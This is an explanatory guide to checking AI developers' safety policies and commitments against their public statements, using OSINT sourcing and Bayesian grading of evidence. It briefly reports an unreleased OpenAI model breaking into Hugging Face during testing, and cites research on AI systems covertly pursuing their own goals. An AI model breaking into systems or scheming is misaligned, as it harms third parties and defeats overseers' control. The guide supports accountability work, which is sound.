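# Checking AI Developers' Safety Claims Against Their Own Public Statements

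## What developers promise and what the public can see

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish policies on how they will test those models for dangerous abilities and what protections they will put in place. They also often discuss their models in launch announcements, job advertisements, interviews and replies on social media. Researchers, journalists and campaigners compare these statements with the policies, looking for models released without the promised safety report, models in use that were never announced, and protections that were promised but never put in place.

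Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. About a month later, it published a short document on the model's testing, which had little information about whether anyone outside Google had taken part. Google had labelled the release "experimental". The campaign group PauseAI UK and 63 parliamentarians replied in the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) that the label made no difference, since a model that anyone on the internet can use is in deployment "in every meaningful sense". Google had promised governments a year earlier that it would test models before deploying them and be open about the testing. Whether it broke that promise depends a good deal on what "deploying" means.

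### The terms

Deployment means making a model available for use. A company can make a model available to everyone, to a few paying customers, to a list of trusted testers, or to nobody outside the company. Much of the argument in later cases is about which of these count as deployment. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff or systems, often before any public release. For example, engineers may have a new model write code or run experiments for months without outsiders knowing. An undisclosed deployment is one that the developer had not made public when it began.

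A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Some companies, including Google, call it a model card. The card may not include everything the developer publishes about the model's safety. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, puts its full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the model cards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes system cards with its releases and a Risk Report covering its models together every three to six months. Someone who finds no safety information in one document therefore has to check the others before complaining.

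A discrepancy is a conflict between a safety claim and another public statement or observable fact, before anyone has shown which is wrong. It becomes a breach once someone shows that the developer failed to do what its policy or commitment requires. Breaches can be small. In the version history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls it found in the policy's first year, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late.

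### Inside a frontier safety policy

A frontier safety policy is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares these policies, which have less in common than their shared vocabulary suggests. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, and eleven describe security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger named safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, so a company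 with a policy has not necessarily promised to halt either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help.

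Evaluations measure a model against these thresholds. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers. It aims to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it tests a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests and gives that version the best available supporting software. Even then, the company treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

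OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High threshold. For a model at Critical, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. For a High cybersecurity model, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users before external release, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

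The clauses in OpenAI's policy on coverage and publication matter most to outsiders, and they are fairly loose. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying, but only for "major deployments", and it may redact or summarise. The policy covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers "significant agents deployed only internally" (agents are models that carry out tasks on their own) if they substantially advance what AI can do. Ordinary updates are exempt unless they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Where coverage is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and OpenAI does not promise in the policy to publish the decision. When an updated model arrives with no new safety report, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether OpenAI breached the policy or the group reviewed the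 model and judged it exempt.

The four policies that come up most often in the documented cases are these:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, of April 2025. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.
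- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, has thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels.
- The Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of xAI (2026), the maker of the Grok models, makes evaluations a precondition for public release and lets the company reserve full functionality for a limited set of trusted parties.

Anthropic's policy has the most specific rule on publishing about internal models. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. These are sabotage by the model in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, which may be some time after staff began using the model. An outsider who learns of a powerful internal model with no published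 analysis therefore has reason to ask about it, but the company may well not have breached its policy.

### Promises to governments

Companies can rewrite their own policies, but the promises they have made to governments are harder to revise quietly. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, but xAI is not among the signatories.

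Two of the eight White House commitments matter here. In the first, companies agreed to have both insiders and outsiders red-team their models, that is, attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour. In the sixth, they agreed to publish reports covering safety evaluations and the "adversarial testing used to determine appropriateness of deployment". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the sixth is the only commitment under which companies agreed to publish anything. A company that says nothing about how it protects its model weights, for example, may still be keeping its promise to protect them. The White House did not set up any way to monitor the other seven.

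The scope is also narrow. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own current best. Neither version requires a company to report on a cheaper, weaker model it releases.

The second set of promises dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have joined since, according to METR. Signatories agreed to publish frontier safety policies, which is one reason there are now so many. Critics most often cite the clauses that appear in the letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. As PauseAI UK quotes them, these clauses commit companies to running safety tests "before deploying" a model, with input from "independent third-party evaluators" as appropriate, providing "public transparency"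 about the process, and disclosing "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part.

These words require less than they first seem to. "As appropriate" leaves the use of outside testers to the company's judgement, and "if at all" means that a company could comply by stating that no outsider was involved. But the clause does appear to rule out giving no answer. The stronger part of the complaint against Google is therefore the letter's claim that the company refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. Companies have not disowned the promises. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated that it "remains committed" to fulfilling those it had made at earlier summits, including Seoul.

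Laws from 2025 and 2026 have made some of these documents binding. The most direct example is California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

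### The kinds of public statement

The comparison checks a company's policies and commitments against everything else the company and its people have made public. It also checks related parts of the policies against each other. The list below runs roughly from text that lawyers have probably read line by line to remarks that nobody checked, though companies differ.

1. Frontier safety policies, and the frameworks that companies write to satisfy regulators. These have version numbers, effective dates and defined terms.
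2. System cards, model cards and risk reports, which describe the testing of particular models as of a particular date.
3. Launch posts, press releases and product pages. Their purpose is to sell the model, so they dwell on how much better it is than the last one.
4. Research papers, technical reports and documentation for software developers, where model names, dates and terms of access often turn up in passing.
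5. Job advertisements, which describe work that a team is doing or wants to start.
6. Prepared talks at conferences and other events.
7. Interviews and podcasts with executives and staff.
8. Replies on social media, by employees or by business partners who have had early access.

Anyone doing a check must choose how far down this list to go. Wang and colleagues, who scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments, used only what companies had deliberately disclosed about themselves, such as blog posts, model cards and safety frameworks. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. However, the method cannot catch a company whose official documents are in order but whose staff have accidentally revealed something different.

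### Four questions

Judging whether a company kept its word involves four questions: was a model deployed, was it tested, were the safeguards in place, and was the public told? Evidence that answers one of these is often useless for the others.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the answer to the first question depends on what "experimental" means, since everyone agrees that the public could use the model. On the fourth question, the dates are clear. The model came out in March and its model card about a month later. The late card doesn't settle the second question, because Google may have run every test it had promised before 25 March and published late, or it may still have been testing while the public was using the model. Neither the release date nor the late card is evidence for or against the safeguards.

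Safeguards are generally the hardest of the four to check from outside because they run on the company's own machines. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outsiders could not tell from the break-in what monitoring OpenAI had been running, and learned this from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Next Web reported his account that the company had underestimated what the model could do and was not running its new monitoring system on it.

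## How a public remark becomes evidence of a mismatch

Few public remarks are as plain as Pachocki's or come from someone so well placed to know the facts. More often, an engineer mentions in passing that customers already have a model the company has not announced, and outsiders have to work out whether this conflicts with anything the company promised. They can use methods from open-source intelligence (OSINT), the collection and analysis of publicly available information to answer a specific question. Armies, police forces and human rights investigators developed these methods for other purposes and have published their rules.

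### From a claim to a finding

A hypothetical developer, Ostrel, promises in its safety policy to publish a system card no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. On 12 April, one of its engineers tells a conference audience that customers "have been running the new model for weeks". Ostrel published its most recent system card in January.

The investigator first needs the exact wording of the promise on the relevant date, including its definitions and exemptions. If customers got the model in March, the policy in force in March applies, even if Ostrel has since replaced it. If that policy required a system card only at "general availability", a private trial with a few customers would not conflict with it.

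The next step is to work out what outsiders should be able to see if the company kept its promise. For Ostrel, this is easy to identify, since there should be a system card dated no later than the first customer's first day. Other promises give outsiders much less to look for. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analyses of risky internal models, for example, starts at a moment outsiders cannot see. It is better to notice this before spending weeks collecting remarks.

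Collection needs care because posts vanish and pages change. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a good guide, written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, for people investigating war crimes and human rights violations. For material that may end up in court, the minimum is the page's web address, its source code and a full-page image with the date and time of capture. OHCHR also recommends recording who made the copy and adding a hash value, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the copy has not changed since the day of capture, but not that the investigator captured the page honestly, so it helps if an independent web archive also has a copy.

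A plain screenshot is good enough for internal notes, but an employee may delete a social media reply once journalists notice it, and the accusation then depends on the saved copy. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) faced a similar problem in *Scheming in the wild* when they searched the social network X for conversations in which AI systems covertly pursued their own goals. They considered public share links, which open the original conversation, highly reliable because users cannot doctor them. They also accepted screenshots, which often came with useful commentary. For a talk, the equivalent of a share link is the organiser's full recording. The investigator should note the speaker's job at the time and the question they were answering, since a clip that starts after the question can make a remark about a test system sound like one about a product.

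The investigator then compares the remark with the promise and checks that both concern the same model, period and kind of use. Ostrel's "new model" might be the one from January, which has a system card. OHCHR wants investigators to record their assumptions as assumptions, and the model's identity is an assumption until other evidence establishes it.

There are usually several innocent explanations. The customers may be testers whom the policy exempts. The engineer may have meant a minor update, or the system card may be on a page that nobody has checked. OHCHR asks investigators to work with several hypotheses at once without favouring any, and to include in their reports any evidence that clears the accused. Each explanation also suggests somewhere to look. For instance, Ostrel's documentation for software developers might list when customers first got access to each model.

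The investigator then asks the company. OHCHR puts contact with outside sources beyond the scope of the Berkeley Protocol, but journalists routinely do it. Narrow questions work best, such as whether anyone outside Ostrel used the model before 12 April and whether the policy covered that use. A reply with dates and model names may settle the matter, and it at least gives outsiders something to check. A reply that Ostrel takes safety seriously is not evidence either way, because the company would send it whether or not it had broken the promise.

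The last step is to grade the finding, which starts as a discrepancy. It becomes a probable breach if the investigator has checked the innocent explanations and non-compliance is clearly more likely than all of them combined. Calling it a breach requires proof, such as an admission by the company or documents that allow no other reading. Public material often doesn't provide such proof. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about using open-source intelligence to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They concluded that it can complement other methods but not replace them, because many of the most informative records, such as internal logs, are not public.

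### Grading the source

How much the engineer's remark is worth as evidence depends partly on how reliable the engineer is. Defence and security agencies have graded sources with a system called the Admiralty Code since the 1940s, as Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) note. The version in the UK government's *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2024), the British military's intelligence doctrine, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for sources that nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that nobody can judge. Analysts have to grade the two separately, because reliable people make mistakes and unreliable people sometimes report something true. For example, a confirmed report from an unreliable source is graded E1.

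A US Army manual, *ATP 2-22.9* (2012), adapts the code to public sources. A source the analysts have not used before starts at F, which means only that the source has no track record. Most engineers who let something slip at a conference would get that grade. The manual also has separate numbers for information that is false by mistake (6) and for deliberate deception (7). This distinction is useful for company statements too, because showing that a statement was false does not show that anybody lied. An investigator who uses these codes has to say which version, since a 6 means something different in the British one.

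An F gives the investigator almost no help in deciding how seriously to take Ostrel's engineer, so the investigator has to look at the particular remark. The speaker's access to the facts probably matters most. The College of Policing's *Intelligence report*, which is guidance for British police officers, separates what a source witnessed from what someone else told them. An engineer who runs Ostrel's servers knows who is using the model, while a recruiter at the same company may have heard about it from a colleague. An executive at a partner company may know which model his staff received but nothing about how it was tested.

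The speaker's motive also matters. Ostrel's engineer may have been trying to impress possible recruits. *ATP 2-22.9* warns that official spokespeople may filter what they release and may give one message in English and another in the local language. AI companies also address several audiences, including investors, customers and regulators, and comparing what each has heard can be revealing.

Specific remarks are better evidence than vague ones because they are easier to prove or disprove. "Three banks have had it since 3 March" is either true or false, but "people are already loving it" could mean many things. OHCHR adds that investigators tend to trust statements made around the time of events more than later recollections.

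A second source helps only if it does not depend on the first. Ten news articles that quote the engineer are still one source. The College of Policing tells officers to make sure that supporting information does not come from the same original source, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed duplicate reports before counting 698 incidents. Partial dependence is harder to spot. Two Ostrel employees may describe the deployment in different words and on different days after hearing about it at the same staff meeting, in which case both would repeat any mistake the speaker made.

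### Putting a number on a remark

Letters and numbers describe a source, but they don't tell the investigator how far to change their mind. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, does:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the investigator's odds before hearing the remark, and the posterior odds are the odds after hearing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the remark if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

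In this example, which uses invented figures, the investigator starts with a 10% probability that Ostrel has an undisclosed deployment. If it does, the probability of a remark like the engineer's is 0.6. If it doesn't, somebody might still say such a thing through confusion or exaggeration, with a probability of 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.05, or 12. Later, a customer with no connection to the engineer describes using the model, and the investigator gives this account a ratio of 5. A newspaper then repeats the engineer's remark. It would have done so whether or not the engineer was right, so the ratio is 1.

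| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Engineer's remark | 12 | 12 to 9 | about 57% |
| Customer's independent account | 5 | 60 to 9 | about 87% |
| Newspaper repeats the engineer | 1 | 60 to 9 | about 87% |

In a real case the investigator would have to guess most of these figures, and the calculation is useful mainly for showing which guesses matter. If loose talk is common at conferences and the true figure is 0.2 rather than 0.05, the ratio falls to 3 and the engineer's remark raises the probability only to 25%. With a prior of 1%, even a ratio of 12 raises it only to about 11%. The UK government has its military analysts state how probable a conclusion is and consider separately how confident they are in that judgement. An investigator could do the same by reporting 57% with low confidence.

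The 0.05 must also be adjusted for how much the investigator searched. Suppose they watched twenty talks by Ostrel staff, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a misleading remark of this kind. The chance of finding at least one is then 64% even if Ostrel has no undisclosed deployment. If Ostrel does have one, the chance is at most 100%, so the ratio is at most about 1.6. OHCHR asks investigators to document their searches, and a reader who doesn't know how many talks contained no such remark will overrate the remark that was found.

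Even the 87% in the table is only the probability of an undisclosed deployment. For there to be a breach, Ostrel's policy must also cover a trial with a few customers. If there is a 70% chance that it does, the probability of a breach is about 61%. More witnesses to the deployment could raise that to at most 70%, while proof that the policy covers such trials would raise it to 87%. Rereading the policy may well be more useful than looking for another witness.

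### When silence counts

A company's silence can also be evidence. Suppose Ostrel promised to run safety tests and has published no results. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 90% of companies in its industry that ran their tests publish something about them, as do 40% of those that did not run them properly. Silence is then six times as likely from a company that did not run its tests properly (60%) as from one that did (10%), which is a likelihood ratio of 6. An investigator who initially saw a 10% chance that Ostrel had not run its tests properly would now put it at 40%.

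In a more secretive industry, 20% of compliant companies and 10% of the others might disclose. Silence would then be about 1.1 times as likely from the others (90% versus 80%), which would raise a suspicion of 10% to only 11%. Silence is therefore useful evidence only where companies normally disclose.

What a company normally discloses varies by subject. If a company published a system card on release day for each of its last eight models but has published none for the ninth, there is good reason to ask about the ninth model's tests. Silence about how the same company protects its model weights is much weaker evidence, because the White House commitments never required anyone to publish that. Similarly, a refusal to comment means very little when it comes from a press office that refuses to comment on almost everything.

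The investigator also has to confirm that the company was silent, which for Google DeepMind means checking its safety reports as well as its model cards.

If the promise was to publish something by a certain date, there is no need for likelihood ratios. The missing document is the failure.

### Remarks that hurt the speaker

A statement against interest is a remark that harms the speaker's own position. Courts have long given such remarks special treatment, on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. A person is very unlikely to make such a remark if it is false, which raises the likelihood ratio. Pachocki's admission about OpenAI's monitoring is a good example because it made his own company look careless. By contrast, a company would like to say in a launch post that its testing was thorough whether or not that is true, so the ratio is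 close to 1.

Whether a damaging remark deserves extra weight as an admission depends on which interest the speaker had in mind when making it. If an executive says that staff have spent months using a model far better than anything on sale, a critic may take this as a confession of undisclosed internal deployment, while investors take it to mean that the company is ahead of its rivals. The executive had a commercial reason to say it, and perhaps to exaggerate, so the remark deserves no extra weight for being damaging.

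Speakers may also lack the facts or not know the policy. A marketing manager who says that nobody tested a model may never have met the people who tested it. Ostrel's engineer may know the facts but not know that a customer trial could require a system card. In that case the engineer had no reason to hold back, so the remark's effect on the company doesn't make it more believable. The remark may still be good evidence, because an engineer with direct access and nothing to hide is often right.

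Loose language probably causes the most trouble. To an engineer, "deployed" can mean running on a company server that a few colleagues can reach. "Tested" can mean anything from an afternoon of trying out prompts to the full set of evaluations in the safety policy. Names are unreliable too, because companies often keep one name through several updates or give a product a different name from the model inside it. Outsiders argued, for example, about which model was behind Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot.

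The simplest check is to see how the same speaker uses the word elsewhere. If Ostrel's engineer has been calling January's model "the new model" in every talk since January, the chance of hearing the remark if there were no undisclosed deployment was higher than 0.05.

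## Safety policies and their revisions

A safety policy is usually easier to interpret than a passing remark because the company worded it carefully and dated it. But companies revise their policies, sometimes several times a year. Anthropic, for example, went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 of its policy during 2026. An investigator who reads only the current text may judge a company's past conduct by a promise it had not yet made, or miss a promise it has since withdrawn.

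### Comparing two versions

The first step is to save a dated copy of each policy on the day it appears and again at regular intervals, since a company can edit a page without changing the version number. System cards also change. In the public change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI recorded on 9 September that it had removed a plot comparing metrics "to reduce confusion". On 22 September it corrected a set of results after finding that it had misconfigured the test. The log shows that the plot was removed, but a reader who wants to see it needs a copy from before 9 September.

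The investigator next compares the copies line by line. Software can mark every added, deleted or altered line, which works well for small revisions. If the company has reorganised the document, nearly every line will differ and the software is not much help. The investigator then has to list every promise in the old version and look for its counterpart in the new one. Deleted promises are the easiest to miss, since nothing in the new text draws attention to them.

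Most companies also describe their changes in a change log or an announcement, and the investigator checks that description against the actual differences between versions. An omission may be innocent, because whoever wrote the description had to decide which changes were important enough to include.

Finally, the investigator classifies each change. A change makes the policy stronger if the company must now do more, or do it sooner or in more cases, and weaker if the reverse is true. It is a clarification if exactly the same conduct complies with the old and new wording. Raising a capability threshold weakens the policy, though it may sound stricter, because fewer models reach the level at which the company must apply safeguards.

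### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

The first version of OpenAI's policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), is dated 18 December 2023. The company replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025 and described the changes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table compares some of the main provisions.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect | In the announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
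| Tests on fine-tuned models | Promised | No general promise | Weaker | No |
| Persuasion by AI | A tracked risk | Outside the framework | Weaker | Yes |
| A rival releases a dangerous model | No stated exception | OpenAI may reduce safeguards, on conditions | Weaker | Yes |
| Critical level for AI research | Model does AI research fully on its own | Superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Weaker | No |
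| Critical level for cyberattacks | Exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stronger | No |
| Safeguards against misbehaviour by the model | Called for only at Critical | Also at High in cybersecurity, before large-scale internal use | Stronger | No |
| Release of dangerous models | Risk after safeguards must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Disputed | Yes |

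OpenAI's change to its testing of fine-tuned models drew the most criticism. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples. In 2023, OpenAI promised to evaluate versions of a model fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse being tested, to measure the worst case it knew of. In version 2, it instead tests a model that hardly ever refuses. Such a model will try to answer a dangerous question, but it may answer better after further training on the subject, which a thief with a copy of the weights could carry out.

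Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI had removed the promise without including the removal in its list of changes. He criticised the company for it but said he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. Other specialists were divided. Fortune (2025) reported that several had commended OpenAI for releasing the update voluntarily. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), compares the versions at length and warns readers not to rely on the incomplete change log in the framework's appendix.

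The omissions don't all favour OpenAI. It also left out of the announcement that it had lowered the bar for Critical in cybersecurity, from exploiting unknown flaws in all software to doing so in many well-defended systems. Mowshowitz considered the cybersecurity thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged", which was a reasonable view in 2025, when no model was near either version. In September 2026, however, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical because it could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". That fits the 2025 wording, and it might not have met the 2023 wording. (Both versions contain a second route to Critical, carrying out novel attacks from start to finish, so Astra might have qualified anyway.)

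Some changes are hard to classify because they strengthen a policy in some respects and weaken it in others. Mowshowitz counts the new biological and chemical thresholds as stronger. At the High level, OpenAI now asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that does not rise as AI improves. But in 2023 a model also reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. In version 2, helping an expert do this counts only toward the Critical level, and the threat must be "highly dangerous".

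The rule on releasing dangerous models is harder still, because OpenAI changed what it measures. Fortune correctly wrote that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk, but the 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI could still release a model that was very dangerous without safeguards if they brought its score down to medium. In version 2, OpenAI measures what the model can do without safeguards and then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Mowshowitz calls this "a rather large retreat" and a few lines later says that it is not a functional change. Both descriptions have some merit. OpenAI could probably release the same models under either rule, but the 2023 version defined medium for each risk area, and version 2's phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves more to the company's judgement.

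Under its exception for rivals, OpenAI reserved only the right to adjust its safeguards, and only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and judging that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune described the exception more broadly, as allowing OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The requirement for public acknowledgement is useful to outsiders because using the exception without announcing it would be a breach.

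### Watchtower

Few people have time to make such comparisons for every company. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, does so on a public dashboard called Watchtower, which tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the project, sorts recent cases by whether companies evaded, ignored or changed their rules. The entries include the dispute over whether OpenAI owed extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group also questions companies and reports their answers.

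This is useful work, and readers can check much of it against the published policies. But the Midas Project wants independent bodies, rather than the companies, to set the standards, and it has more reason to publicise a weakened promise than a strengthened one. Its summaries can also make it unclear whether a company changed a rule or broke it. Gallagher's article opens with the charge that the companies "aren't following their own rules", yet the case she considers most important is Anthropic changing its rules. Readers can best use Watchtower to find changes and then read them in the original policies.

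### Anthropic's version 3.0 and its second framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to consist of promises to put matching safeguards in place, or pause, if a model reached a certain capability. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause development when it could not meet its safety requirements.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. Gallagher reports his argument that a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. That created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments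 while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky concedes that a safety policy gave his own company a reason to underestimate its models. His remark deserves little extra weight for seeming to go against his interest, because it also supports the decision he was defending. It is still plausible, since any rule that imposes severe consequences for a particular test result gives the people running the test a reason to avoid that result. If he is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders can watch for this in its published reports.

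Critics see the change as confirming a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient" because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for frontier models would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Gallagher agrees. She writes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is close to Kaplan's explanation. But Kaplan's reasoning leads to weaker promises until competitors make the same ones, while Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards and check them.

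Without the commitment to pause, Anthropic has less reason to understate what a model can do, but Karnofsky's argument leaves out that the company has also promised less if the model turns out to be dangerous. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the old promise when doing so became expensive, which nobody outside the company can know.

Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic had also released a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it used to satisfy the law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. In her view, the law enforces only Anthropic's vague promises, not its detailed ones. She expects that an auditor would probably find the company in compliance with the framework, because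 Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. If the company failed, it would pay at most $1 million per violation.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its own safety policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's thresholds for computing power. These differences are a fair reason to keep the documents separate, and a company that is legally liable for every sentence of an ambitious policy may well stop writing ambitious policies. But an investigator then has to say which document a model conflicts with. A release that conflicts with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may be legal, and one that satisfies the compliance framework may still fall short of what the company has told the public.

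### The version that counts

Suppose that Anthropic had been unable to meet its own safety requirements for a model in January 2026 and had kept developing it anyway. Nobody has shown that this happened. Under the policy then in force, the company would have broken its promise to pause. Someone who checked the same conduct against version 3.0 a month later would have found no violation, because the new version no longer contained that promise.

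A check has to use the version of a policy in force at the time of the conduct. A later revision does not excuse an earlier breach, and a company cannot breach a commitment it had not yet made. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller one that August, six months after the deadline it had set itself. A critic could fairly say that xAI had no finished policy when it released a model in May 2025, but not that the model failed to meet the August policy.

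The date of the conduct is not always obvious. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised tests on fine-tuned models as part of deciding whether a model was safe to deploy. Version 2, published right before the release of o3, dropped that promise. The natural reading is that the tests were not due until release, so OpenAI withdrew the promise in time and did not breach it, though it is fair to ask the company about the timing. One could also argue that the promise covered o3, because OpenAI presumably did much of the testing while the 2023 version was still in force.

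A change that a company announces is not a breach either. Companies promise to follow their policies, but they generally reserve the right to amend them. OpenAI has called its framework a "living document" since 2023. If critics treated every revision as a broken promise, companies would have good reason to write vague policies that never needed revising. The revised policy must still satisfy any promise the company made to others. At the Seoul summit, for example, companies promised governments that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, and a company that deleted its framework could hardly claim to have kept that promise. It is debatable whether removing one central commitment would also break it.

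OpenAI was only partly open about dropping its promise on fine-tuned models. It published the new framework in full, so anyone could find the change by comparing the old and new texts, as Adler did. He showed that the company's account of the framework did not match the text, not that the company had failed to follow the framework.

A check is more useful if it reports both whether the company complied with the policy version in force and whether it would have complied with an earlier version, such as the one it had when it signed the Seoul commitments. The second result can reveal a change in conduct that a weakened policy now permits, though failing the older version is not itself a breach. Dates also matter for scorecards such as the AI Safety Index, because a grade for a policy applies only to the version the graders read.

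### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach Critical prompted OpenAI's next revision and also led the company to pause some of its work. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it "will evolve" the framework, with outside organisations taking part. Axios went further in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reporting after a briefing that the company was already rewriting the document. Axios and The Next Web added that most of the framework dates from 2023, which understates how much OpenAI changed it in April 2025.

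OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 of its safety policy by early December 2026. It announced version 2 on the day of its release, so publishing a replacement without an announcement would depart from that practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards from training to deployment. The rewrite of the policy is supposed to cover the same topics, but OpenAI seems not to have released version 3 with the paper. Version 2 therefore remains the text to check OpenAI's models against, and the company used version 2's thresholds when it assessed Astra.

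OpenAI has changed its practice without waiting for the new text. In the August post, OpenAI wrote that it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. These requirements are stricter than anything in version 2, but they appear in a blog post with no version number. An investigator should save a copy of the post, because it may be the only dated record of OpenAI's requirements for itself between the two versions.

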